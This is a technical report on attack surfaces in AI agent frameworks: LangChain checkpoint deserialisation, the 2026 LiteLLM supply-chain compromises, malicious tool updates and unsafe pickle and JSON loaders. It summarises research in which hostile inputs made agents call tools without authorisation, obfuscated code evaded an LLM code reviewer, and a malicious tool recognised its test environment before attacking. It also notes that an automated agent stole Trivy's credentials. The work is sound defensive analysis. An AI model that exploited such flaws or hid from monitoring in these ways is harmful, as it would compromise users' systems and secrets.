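# Supply-chain attack surfaces in AI agent frameworks: serialisation libraries, stored agent state and exposed credentials

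## What an agent framework stores, loads and is trusted with

An AI agent framework is a software library or server that connects a language model to tools, data, memory and other services. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that sends the model text, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply calls for, such as searching a database or sending an email, and feeds the result back to the model for another round. The framework supplies the code for this loop and the connectors to common models and databases, so developers do not have to write their own.

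Most developers install a framework from a public package index, which brings in further packages written by other people. The framework and these packages form the application's software supply chain, and a flaw in one package can affect applications whose developers never chose it. Much of an organisation's data also passes through the framework. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) lists user prompts, retrieved documents, remembered conversations and the keys used for paid access to the model. Tokarev's employer, Cyera, sells data-security software and so has an incentive to overstate the problem, but frameworks do handle these kinds of data in normal use.

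### LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow

LangChain is a Python library that dates from October 2022 and is maintained by a company of the same name. *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph* (Runkle, 2026) describes a LangChain agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop. The library also offers integrations with many models and data stores.

LangGraph followed in January 2024, for agents that need more control and have to save their progress. The developer lays out the work as a graph in which each node is a step and the connections determine which steps can follow. In one of Runkle's examples, a pipeline for rental applications, a model extracts income and credit history from the documents, then ordinary code scores them and passes the borderline cases to a person. LangGraph runs the nodes, records progress, and can resume after a crash or a wait for human approval. LangChain's own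 agents now run on top of LangGraph, so a developer who writes only LangChain code depends on both.

Langflow is a visual builder that runs as a server. Users connect components on a canvas to make a flow, and they can edit the Python source of any component. They can then export the flow as a JSON file (a common text format for structured data) or let other programs call it over the web. Running as a server matters for security because outsiders can reach a library such as LangChain only through the application a developer has built around it, whereas Langflow itself listens for connections as soon as it starts, by default on the local machine. Langflow also accepts Python code as part of its normal operation.

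### One request to a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop has built a support agent with LangChain and LangGraph. A customer types: "Order 10482 arrived broken. Can I have my money back?"

Anyone with a browser could have written that message. The program that receives it runs as a single process on the shop's server and can read every file its operating-system account can read. It also holds the password to the order database and the key to the model provider. At this first step, it does little more than copy the message's text into the agent's state, which is everything the agent has to keep between steps.

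Next the process loads a prompt configuration, which describes the instructions that surround the customer's words. Developers with many prompts can keep them in separate files, and as Tokarev explains, a LangChain configuration may name further files to read:

```json
{
  "template_path": "refund_policy.txt",
  "examples": "polite_replies.json"
}
```

Loading this prompt template looks harmless because the shop's own developer wrote it. On a platform where users share templates, a stranger may have written it, and the loader would still use the server's permissions to open the files named in it.

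The framework sends the assembled text to the model, which replies with some prose, a structured request to run the order-lookup tool with the number 10482, and metadata about the response. Because the model's input included the customer's message, the customer has some influence over every field in the reply. If the message had contained an instruction aimed at the model, and the model had followed it, that would have been prompt injection. Tokarev advises treating all model output as untrusted, including the metadata. Developers easily forget the metadata because it looks like the framework's own data.

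The framework now runs the lookup using the agent's account on the shop's database. The customer has no account there, but influenced the text that the agent is acting on. LangChain's *security policy* recommends assuming that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow. If the database account can delete orders, the developer should assume the agent may delete them. A read-only account would be safer for a lookup.

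The record that comes back includes content from other sources, such as the delivery note the customer typed and the status a courier's system filled in. It may also contain more than anyone meant to show. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical shop assistant that receives session identifiers and internal customer numbers with each order, because the shop's interface returns more fields than the web page displays. A customer who asks for the order's "technical details" may then get these identifiers without breaking into anything.

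LangGraph saves a copy of the agent's state at each step, called a checkpoint. The component that writes checkpoints to a database and reads them back is the checkpointer. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a two-node graph that leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. By the same count, the shop's agent leaves five, because it called the model, looked up the order and called the model again. Unless the developer changes the default, each checkpoint contains the full state, so a home address that enters the state with the order record is also in every later checkpoint. The checkpointer can encrypt what it saves, but the developer has to turn encryption on.

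A checkpoint begins as objects in the program's memory, such as messages, dates and numbers, but a database stores text or bytes. Serialisation converts the objects into that form, and deserialisation rebuilds them. The saved data has to record each value's type, or a date would come back as plain text. To rebuild some types of object, the program calls a function named in the saved data, so loading the data can run code. LangGraph's default serialiser uses JSON and a compact binary format called MessagePack. It uses pickle, Python's own, more permissive format, only if the developer enables it.

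The shop requires a member of staff to approve refunds, so the agent pauses overnight. When someone clicks "approve" in the morning, the application gives LangGraph the thread identifier, which links all the checkpoints of one conversation. LangGraph fetches the latest checkpoint, rebuilds the state and continues from the next step. The identifier is a lookup key and does not verify who sent it, so the application must check that the thread belongs to the person asking. If the customer writes again instead, LangGraph adds the new message to the old state. LangChain warns that new input does not clear a thread, so a hostile sentence from yesterday can still be part of the model's input today.

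The agent usually writes the state it later resumes from, using material from the customer, the model and the order database. But LangGraph also has a function for editing saved state, which a support tool might use, and anyone who can write to the checkpoint database could alter a row directly. The code that reads the row runs in the same process as before and can reach the same files and keys.

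### Trust boundaries and attack surface

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters code that acts on it with more authority. The shop's agent has trust boundaries at the loader, which opens whatever file a configuration names, the lookup, which runs on the model's request, and the checkpointer, which rebuilds the agent's state from whatever the database returns.

The attack surface is all the places an outsider can reach, such as the chat box, a file-upload form or a login page. Some trust boundaries lie on the attack surface and others lie well behind it. Customers cannot connect to the checkpoint database, but Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, showed that an outsider could get a forged checkpoint read without ever writing to the database. The attack worked where an application let users choose the search terms for old checkpoints and stored the checkpoints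 in SQLite, a small file-based database. A web application firewall filters incoming web requests at the attack surface, while the hand-over from database to agent happens behind it. Removing the search page would shrink the attack surface, but the checkpointer would still trust its database, so an attacker who found another route to the database could exploit the same trust.

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of hand-over in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*. They ran twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, using the same model with each framework. Hostile inputs led agents to call tools without authorisation. Permissions also failed to hold when one tool's output fed another, or when one agent delegated work to a second. The model was gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old by the standards of late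 2026, so a stronger one might well resist more of the hostile text. A stronger model would help less with another weakness they found, where a file check was out of date by the time the file was used, because ordinary code performs that check.

Five boundaries run through the shop's agent:

- **Installed packages.** Code from the package index runs with the application's full rights once the program imports it. The shop crosses this boundary before the first customer arrives.
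- **Serialised data.** The question here is what the deserialiser will agree to build, whoever supplied the bytes.
- **Stored state.** This one concerns the checkpoint database: who can write rows, and who can influence the query that fetches them.
- **Files and flows.** Prompt configurations name other files, uploads arrive with file names attached, and a Langflow flow may contain Python code.
- **Credentials.** The process lends its database password and its paid accounts to whatever makes the call. Credentials are also what an intruder hopes to find after crossing any of the other four.

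### Names and scores for flaws

Remote code execution means that an outsider makes a server run code of their choosing. It is usually the worst outcome, because that code has all the permissions of the process it runs in. In the shop, it could reach the order database, the model account and every stored conversation. Many flaws only leak a file or a password, although a leaked password can be enough to cause serious harm.

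Each publicly disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that vendors and defenders can refer to it unambiguously. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10; scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. Tokarev reported three flaws to LangChain in December 2025. CVE-2025-68664, in the library's serialisation code, scored 9.3. A path traversal, in which a supplied file path leads outside the permitted directory, scored 7.5. The third, an SQL injection, in which a database runs part of an input as a command, scored 7.3. Porat used this same flaw to get the forged checkpoint read.

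A score rates a flaw in general, so it is a poor guide to the risk on a particular server. According to Porat, that SQL injection endangers only teams that host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the search filter. A team that keeps its checkpoints in PostgreSQL does not run the affected code. But 7.3 understates the risk to a team that meets all three conditions, because Porat combined the flaw with a second one and achieved remote code execution.

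### How widely developers use them

The download figures here come from pepy.tech for *langchain*, *langchain-core* and *langgraph*, and from PyPI Stats for *langflow*. Both services tally the download records published by PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

| Package | Downloads in one month | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| langchain | 159.0 million | early November 2026 |
| langchain-core | 158.0 million | late November 2026 |
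| langgraph | 61.4 million | mid to late November 2026 |
| langflow | 81,262 | around January 2026 |

These download counts do not measure deployments or users. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate": the installer's cache lowers them, scripts can inflate them, and private copies of the index can push them either way. For a popular library, automated builds are probably the largest distortion. Many teams rebuild and test their software on temporary machines after every change. According to a contributor to the Python forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, many of those machines keep no lasting cache, so they download the same packages again. A team that rebuilds its agent fifty times a day can therefore add fifty downloads a day while running one server. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* say there is no easy way to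 separate downloads by automated builds from the rest.

Adding download counts across packages can also count one installation twice, because langchain requires langchain-core. That dependency is probably why the two packages' monthly figures are nearly equal. Tokarev's total of about 847 million combines three LangChain packages in this way. It is also far lower than the pepy.tech count, which had reached 3.43 billion for langchain alone by November 2026. Eight months of downloads at the current rate would not account for the difference, so the two totals are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

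Langflow's count, by contrast, understates its use, because PyPI does not record downloads of its desktop program or ready-made container image, and a single Langflow server may serve a whole department. Langflow's supply chain also extends far beyond its own code. Version 1.7.1 required more than a hundred other packages, 26 of them with names that begin with "langchain".

Download counts by version are more useful to a defender than the totals. In the three months to late November 2026, pepy.tech counted 10.7 million downloads of langchain-core 0.1.53, about 2.3 per cent of the total. That version is older than every release Tokarev lists as a fix.

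## Imported packages: inherited flaws and malicious releases

A vulnerable dependency contains an accidental flaw, which every application that installs the affected version inherits, while a malicious dependency contains code added to attack the people who install it. Security writers call both supply-chain risks, but the remedies differ and sometimes conflict.

CVE-2025-68664, the serialisation flaw that scored 9.3, made LangChain's core package a vulnerable dependency. According to The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025), it affects langchain-core versions below 0.3.81 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A team on 1.2.0 is therefore exposed, even though the lower-numbered 0.3.81 contains a fix. Installing a fixed version removes the flaw. Until then, an attacker can exploit it only by getting suitable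 data into the application.

LiteLLM, a Python package and server that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface, had malicious releases in March 2026. GitLab lists them under "Embedded Malicious Code" in its advisory database and tells users to downgrade, because the newest versions were the dangerous ones. The code may already have copied every key on the machine, which downgrading cannot undo. OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, gave the incident a record with the prefix MAL, which marks malicious packages. The same releases also have an ordinary advisory number, PYSEC-2026-2, which Schaumann (2026) circulated on a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, so the databases do not fully separate malicious packages from ordinary flaws.

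### Is a flaw in LangChain a supply-chain attack?

In a supply-chain attack in the strict sense, an attacker alters software on its way to the victim. The LangChain flaw does not fit this definition because LangChain's own developers introduced it by mistake. Anyone who exploits it attacks one application at a time, through that application's own inputs.

Tokarev uses the term more broadly. He argues that a flaw in LangChain's core reaches every library that wraps or extends it, and calls this a supply-chain dynamic. He also claims that the weaknesses he found belong to the same categories as those behind the Trivy compromise, which led to the attack on LiteLLM. This comparison is loose. By his own account, the Trivy incident began when a build system ran a stranger's code with access to the project's secrets. That is a failure at a trust boundary, but it involved no SQL injection or path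 traversal.

The broad usage is helpful because a team that never chose LangChain must first find out that it has the package, whether the problem is an inherited flaw or a malicious release. The strict usage is more helpful when the team chooses its defences, because updating quickly removes an inherited flaw but can also install a malicious release.

### Packages that nobody chose

A transitive dependency is a package that arrives because another package needs it. Suppose the online shop wants to summarise product reviews and installs a small library called `review-summary`. The library's own requirements include this line:

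```
langchain-core>=1.0
```

The installer then also fetches langchain-core and everything langchain-core requires, although the shop's list of chosen packages still has only one entry. Because `>=1.0` permits any later release, the installer will normally take the newest one. If the shop rebuilds its application an hour later without changing a line, the new build may contain different code.

The command `pip show langchain-core` prints the installed version and the packages that require it, so a developer can trace where it came from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks and other tools might have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM as a dependency, for people who had never asked for it.

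### When a package's code runs

Importing a Python module runs it. Take a harmless file called `greeting.py`:

```python
print("This line runs during the import")

def greet(name):
    return "Hello, " + name
```

A program that contains only `import greeting` prints the message, although it never calls `greet`. A malicious package could likewise read a password file during import, before any of the program's login checks, input validation or human approvals.

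Some packages run code even earlier. If a package comes as source rather than as a prebuilt file, installing it runs its build script. A package can also place a `.pth` file in Python's library folder. Python reads these files whenever it starts and executes any line that begins with `import`, so the package's code can run inside programs that don't use the package.

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of *mistralai*, the package for Mistral's models, containing malware that ran on import. LiteLLM (2026) explained that its software was safe because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never imports the package.

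### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the series of automatic jobs that tests each change and publishes new releases. There, it often runs in the same environment as valuable keys.

Tokarev dates the start of the incident to late February. Anyone on GitHub can copy a public project, creating what is known as a fork, and propose changes from it. One of Trivy's workflows used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which let code from a stranger's fork run with access to Trivy's secrets and permission to change the project. An automated agent found this flaw and stole credentials.

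Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Tokarev says it missed some. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the rotation "was not atomic". The work took a few days, and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. Aqua says an attacker with one working token could therefore have read the new secrets as they appeared, but does not say that this happened. A team can prevent this by revoking every old credential before issuing any new ones, though its own systems will stop working in between.

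On 19 March a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP returned. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4, and to change 75 of the 76 version tags of *trivy-action*, which runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that its owner can move to different code, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag would have received the malicious code. According to Tokarev, the scans still worked normally while the added code collected tokens and keys.

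LiteLLM's maintainers believe that a compromised copy of the Trivy scanner read the project's permanent keys for publishing releases during a scan (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). By their account, the project's pipeline fetched Trivy without fixing its version, and all the pipeline's jobs shared one environment, which held the keys as ordinary variables.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), both versions contained malicious code in the proxy server's main file that ran when a program imported that module, and 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started. Endor Labs told ITPro (*LiteLLM PyPI compromise*) that the malicious code was only in the packages on PyPI. A developer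 who read LiteLLM's public source code would therefore not have found it.

The code searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else. Endor Labs also found code that tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers together). This code installed a backdoor that could fetch further programs and would have remained after the package was deleted.

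A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found that his computer had run out of memory shortly after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the `.pth` file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, without end. FutureSearch reported the package, and PyPI quarantined both malicious versions of LiteLLM about 40 minutes after the first upload. Without the bug, they would probably have stayed up longer.

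The attackers may also have tried to slow the response. At 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that the project owner's account had closed the public report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots had spammed the discussion. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, a period much longer than the 40 minutes.

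### Estimates of the damage

Nobody has published a reliable count of infected machines. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeats unnamed sources' claim of up to 500,000 downloads, and adds that the exact number will probably never be known. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counted more than 1,000 compromised environments and expected over 10,000, but Tokarev cites those figures for the whole Trivy campaign. He also cites the security company Wiz as saying that 36 per cent of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, which measures how common the package is rather than how many environments installed the malicious versions.

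The most substantial estimates came in August. The security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. Both firms may have used the same archive, so the similarity of their figures is weak confirmation. A company's domain could also appear in the archive because a supplier or a single employee had installed the package.

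### The second compromise, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, but attackers got a malicious release through the new one in October. That release is a useful second test of the defences.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that somebody at LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) describes what followed. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an experimental agent platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to run workflows that stole two engineers' tokens.

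Normally only an account locked to one device could approve a LiteLLM release. The team had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Early reports described a different route, through logs on an exposed server, and LiteLLM has since said that some of what it first believed was wrong.

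Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, though automated builds probably account for many of them. The attackers also published container images, including the one tagged `latest`, so this attack put users of the official image at risk, unlike the one in March.

Like 1.82.8, the October release ran whenever Python started. Pip is a Python program, so IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* repeats the advice not to run pip until the malicious files are gone. LiteLLM's March notice had told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`, which would normally have run the malware again on a machine with 1.82.8.

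### Updates to an agent's tools

Agents also load tools, small programs that a model can call, which receive updates from outside. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a trusted tool becomes malicious. They used seven frameworks, mostly for coding agents: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They did not test LangChain.

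The researchers wrote a harmless tool that tidied up text and put it through a code review before first use. They then replaced it with an update that had the same name and description and still tidied text correctly. Depending on the test, the update also sent a fake credential file to the researchers' server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. The frameworks loaded the update with the original tool's permissions.

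In the main experiment, with 2,100 planned tasks across the seven frameworks, the hidden action succeeded every time, and 99.6 per cent of the tasks still produced the right text. Over all the experiments, which added other models and tools, the attack succeeded in 97.6 per cent of cases. In 33 of the failures, the model had passed badly formed data, so neither the tool's normal function nor the attack could run. The hidden code needed only an ordinary call to the tool. A comparison update that instead put instructions in the tool's description worked only 20.2 per cent of the time, because the model often did not follow them.

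The near-perfect success rate is less surprising given that the researchers controlled the tool and its updates, and supplied a one-off approval wherever a framework required one. The result shows that none of the seven frameworks independently checked the new code, but it is not an estimate of how often attackers could gain control of a real tool's updates.

The tests of countermeasures were more informative. When the researchers sent the update itself through the language-model code review, it rejected 98.3 per cent of the malicious versions, but only 6.7 per cent after they disguised the code with PyArmor, a commercial program that makes Python code hard to read. Running each update in isolation and monitoring it worked better. All 30 runs of the malicious tool raised an alert, and none of the 30 harmless runs did. But a version that could recognise the test environment did nothing harmful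 there and attacked afterwards.

Kan and colleagues conclude that permission should apply only to the exact code someone examined, so any change requires a new decision. A lockfile can partly enforce this for ordinary Python packages.

### Lockfiles with hashes

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package an application uses, including the transitive ones. It can also store a hash for each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If the contents change, so does the hash. An entry looks like this, with the hash shortened:

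```
litellm==1.82.6 \
    --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e...
```

A team that installed from a lockfile written before 24 March would not have received the malicious release, because its installer would have kept fetching the older version. LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because its build used a fixed list of versions. The hash adds protection if someone replaces a file without changing its version number. TeamPCP did something similar to the Trivy tags, and LiteLLM has since begun to identify its pipeline components by hash.

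The protection fails if a team updates its lockfile while the malicious release is available. Many teams use a program that proposes updates as soon as they appear, and accepting the update during those 40 minutes would have recorded the malicious file's hash in the lockfile. Every later installation would then have checked the file against that hash and accepted it.

A lockfile can also keep a vulnerable version in use. After the March attack, the advice was to return to LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version. A month later, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the part of its server that checks API keys, which affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that ran the server and had left its lockfile at 1.82.6 was still using a vulnerable version.

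### Waiting before a new release

An installer can ignore any release younger than a set age, such as seven days. A one-day wait would have been enough to block both malicious LiteLLM releases, even for a team that updated its packages every hour, because the March versions were available for about 40 minutes and the October version for 1 hour 44 minutes.

A waiting period might also have protected LiteLLM itself. The malicious Trivy version was five days old when the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, so a seven-day wait would have kept that Trivy version out of the pipeline. A wait based only on version numbers would not have helped with the altered tags, because those appeared to be old releases. LiteLLM's maintainers put a waiting period on their list of improvements after March.

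Security companies that examine new packages as they appear can discover malware even if ordinary users all wait a week before installing a release. In March, the discovery depended on someone who had installed the release early. In October, however, several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). The wait gives these companies time to work, but it does not protect against malware that they fail to recognise within the week.

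Waiting to install new releases is risky when a release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that Sysdig saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, about 36 hours after the advisory reached the main vulnerability feeds. If the fix and the advisory had come out together, a team with a seven-day wait would have remained exposed for about five and a half days after the first attempts, while a team with a one-day wait would have updated about 12 hours before them. LiteLLM released the fix before the advisory, so the actual exposure would have been shorter. But even a one-day wait can be too long, since attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow within about 20 hours of its disclosure.

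In October, LiteLLM (2026) argued that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack, and announced a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most serious flaws before LiteLLM publishes them. Organisations with access can update early, but everyone else will still get the fix at the same time as attackers get the information they need.

Exempting security updates from the wait resolves most of the conflict, but the exemption has to be narrow. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer counted 79 security fixes in LiteLLM in one month, 25 of them to access control. If every release that contains a security fix can skip the wait, releases of a package like LiteLLM will hardly ever be delayed. The exemption also can't safely depend on how the project describes a release, because an attacker who controls the maintainers' accounts can call a malicious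 release an urgent fix. In March, the owner's account was apparently already being used against the people who reported the problem.

A more careful rule would keep the seven-day wait as the default and let a named person exempt a single version. That person should first confirm from an outside source that the flaw is real, and check that the team runs the affected code. LiteLLM adds its security fixes to its four most recent release lines, so a team can often take an update that contains little besides the fix, which leaves less new code to check.

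### Publisher attestations

An attestation is a signed statement, attached to a package, that identifies the source repository and build process that produced it. A user's installer can require a valid attestation before accepting the package.

Checking attestations could have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release in March. The attackers uploaded files that LiteLLM's pipeline had not built, so they could not have provided a genuine attestation from that pipeline. The check would have required LiteLLM to attach attestations to every release and users to insist on them. LiteLLM's maintainers began work on signed releases only after the attack.

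In October the attackers used LiteLLM's real pipeline. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a check for its signature would have passed. The one visible clue was in the container image's build records, which gave the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. A rule requiring an exact match might have caught the extra hyphen, but only if the user had set it up in advance.

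Even a perfect attestation shows only where code came from, not what it does. Kan and colleagues likewise point out that an update signed by a maintainer can pass every check of origin and still be malicious.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing lets a project publish to PyPI without a permanent key. The project names the workflow that may upload its releases, and when that workflow runs, PyPI gives it a credential that expires within minutes.

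Only the maintainers can adopt this. It would probably have prevented the March attack as it happened, because the compromised scanner would have had no permanent PyPI key to steal. The publishing job would also have needed a separate environment, because the scanner could otherwise have stolen the temporary credential or changed the package before publication. LiteLLM made both changes in its new pipeline at the end of March.

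Trusted publishing was therefore already in place in October, but it did not stop the attack. The attackers had the GitHub tokens of people who were allowed to run the publishing workflow, so PyPI issued a valid credential for a malicious release. Requiring approval from a separate device might have blocked the release, because a stolen token could not supply that approval, but LiteLLM had relaxed the requirement that week.

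### Software inventories

A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions in each application. With a current inventory, a team could have searched for LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 within minutes of the warning and known which machines' keys to replace. The inventory would not have stopped the release, since it only records what the team has installed.

An inventory is the most useful of these measures against inherited flaws, because a program can compare it with new advisories every day. Lockfiles and attestations do not show that a genuine package contains a mistake. The inventory has to include transitive dependencies, or it will miss LangChain when another package has installed it, which is when developers most need the reminder. The comparison also has to continue after the first fix. Tokarev notes that langchain-core 1.2.5 repaired the serialisation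 flaw but not the path traversal, which needed 1.2.22.

Inventories of running servers can miss build machines, which may exist for only a few minutes and often hold publishing keys. A build machine that installed LiteLLM at 10:50 on 24 March could have leaked its secrets and been deleted before anyone checked it. To find such cases, LiteLLM published scripts contributed by its users that search saved GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two malicious versions.

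## Deserialisation: how reading data can run code

Even an agent built entirely from genuine packages has to read data that outsiders can influence. Deserialisation means rebuilding objects from stored data. It is unsafe when the data determines which class or function the program calls during rebuilding, and the available choices include a harmful one. A class defines a type of object, and creating an object usually runs some of the class's code. An attacker who can influence the data can exploit this. Vulnerability databases file such flaws under CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data".

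### A saved date

Suppose the shop's agent has to save the date of a refund. A general-purpose format could record the name of the function that makes dates, along with the numbers to give it:

```json
{"call": "datetime.date", "with": [2026, 3, 24]}
```

The code that reads the record back might look like this:

```python
import importlib

def rebuild(record):
    module, name = record["call"].rsplit(".", 1)
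    function = getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)
    return function(*record["with"])
```

The code imports the module `datetime`, finds `date` inside it and calls `date` with 2026, 3 and 24, which produces a date object. This is convenient because nothing in the code is specific to dates, so the same few lines can restore almost any type of object. But if the record names `builtins.print` and the text "hello", the server prints "hello". The same lines would also call a function that deletes a file or starts another program, with whatever file name or command the record supplied.

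The record contains only a name and some values, not program code. The harmful code would be an ordinary part of Python that is already on the server. Checking that the result is a date wouldn't help, because the function would already have run.

A safer format uses a fixed set of type names:

```json
{"type": "date", "value": "2026-03-24"}
```

Here the developer writes a line of code to handle the word `date`, and the loader reports an error for any word without such code. An attacker who controls the record can still falsify the date, and perhaps get an undeserved refund, but they can't make the server call a different function.

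### What the data can select in four formats

| Format | What the stored data can select | What can run during loading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain JSON | Text, numbers, true, false, null, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values) | Only the JSON reader |
| JSON with an object-rebuilding hook | Whatever the hook looks up | The hook and anything it calls |
| MessagePack with extension types | A type number and some bytes | The handler for that number and anything it calls |
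| Pickle with default settings | Any class or function Python can import, and its arguments | Almost anything |

Plain JSON has no notation for a date or a custom class. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker execute arbitrary code. The documentation's *json* page warns that malicious JSON can use up a lot of processor time and memory, and recommends limiting the size of the data to be parsed.

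Python's JSON reader also accepts an optional function called an object hook. The reader passes every dictionary it finds to the hook and uses whatever the hook returns in its place. A hook that recognises only the word `date` adds little risk. Using the `rebuild` function above as the hook, with a small change to let other dictionaries through, would make JSON about as dangerous as pickle. The file is JSON in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the loader to see which kind of hook it uses.

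MessagePack stores similar basic values in binary form and adds extension types, each made up of a small whole number and some bytes. The application decides what most of the numbers mean and supplies a handler for each. A handler that reads the bytes as a time can produce only a time, but a handler can also read a function's name from the bytes and call that function, as LangGraph's default serialiser does for some types of object.

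In pickle, calling functions is part of the format itself. A pickle is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. This is how pickle stores the refund date, without a few bookkeeping instructions:

```
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'datetime'
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'date'
STACK_GLOBAL                          (import datetime.date)
SHORT_BINBYTES    b'\x07\xea\x03\x18'   (2026, 3, 24)
TUPLE1
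REDUCE                                (call it with those bytes)
STOP
```

Python normally writes these instructions when it saves an object, but an attacker can write them by hand. The Python documentation demonstrates this with a short pickle that imports the function for running system commands and uses it to print "hello world". It also notes that a developer can inspect a suspicious file with `python -m pickletools`, which lists the instructions without executing them.

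A program can restrict what pickle can load by replacing the function that looks up names. The documentation's example permits five harmless types from Python's `builtins` module, such as `range` and `set`, and refuses everything else. The allowlist has to name individual types because `builtins` also contains `eval`, which runs text as Python code.

### How common pickle still is

The best measurements of pickle use come from machine-learning models rather than agents, but the loading mechanism is the same. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. In March 2025, about 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that monthly downloads of such repositories grew from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two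 years.

These download counts overstate how often people load pickles. About 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also offered the model as SafeTensors, a format that stores only the model's numerical values, and many of those users may never have loaded the pickle. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month.

PyTorch, the main library for building such models, now defaults to a restricted pickle loader that allows only functions on an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and found that 219 (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that needed a function the loader blocks. One library, flair, turned the restriction off so that its models would load, which left its users without the allowlist's protection when loading them.

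The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, reads a library's source code and works out which classes and functions the library's models need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 per cent of the 252 harmless ones. A team that cannot load one harmless model in five will be tempted to switch the tool off. The perfect blocking rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the malicious models was designed to defeat PickleBall. Existing scanners had already identified 82 of them, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. An attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

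### JSON loaders that ran code

Some libraries avoid pickle and present their JSON-based formats as a safe alternative. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two such libraries, Keras and Skops, and found six flaws that let a malicious model file run arbitrary code.

A Keras file uses JSON to describe the layers of a model. Before Keras 3.9, the JSON could also name a function from elsewhere in Python, which Keras would import and treat as a layer. Even with `safe_mode` turned on, a file could therefore name a function that starts other programs, much as a record could with `rebuild`.

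Keras responded by restricting imports mainly to its own modules. The researchers bypassed this with a file that called a Keras function to turn off safe mode, then used Keras's model loader without that protection. Allowing whole modules had the same weakness as allowing all of `builtins`, because both include functions that an attacker can misuse.

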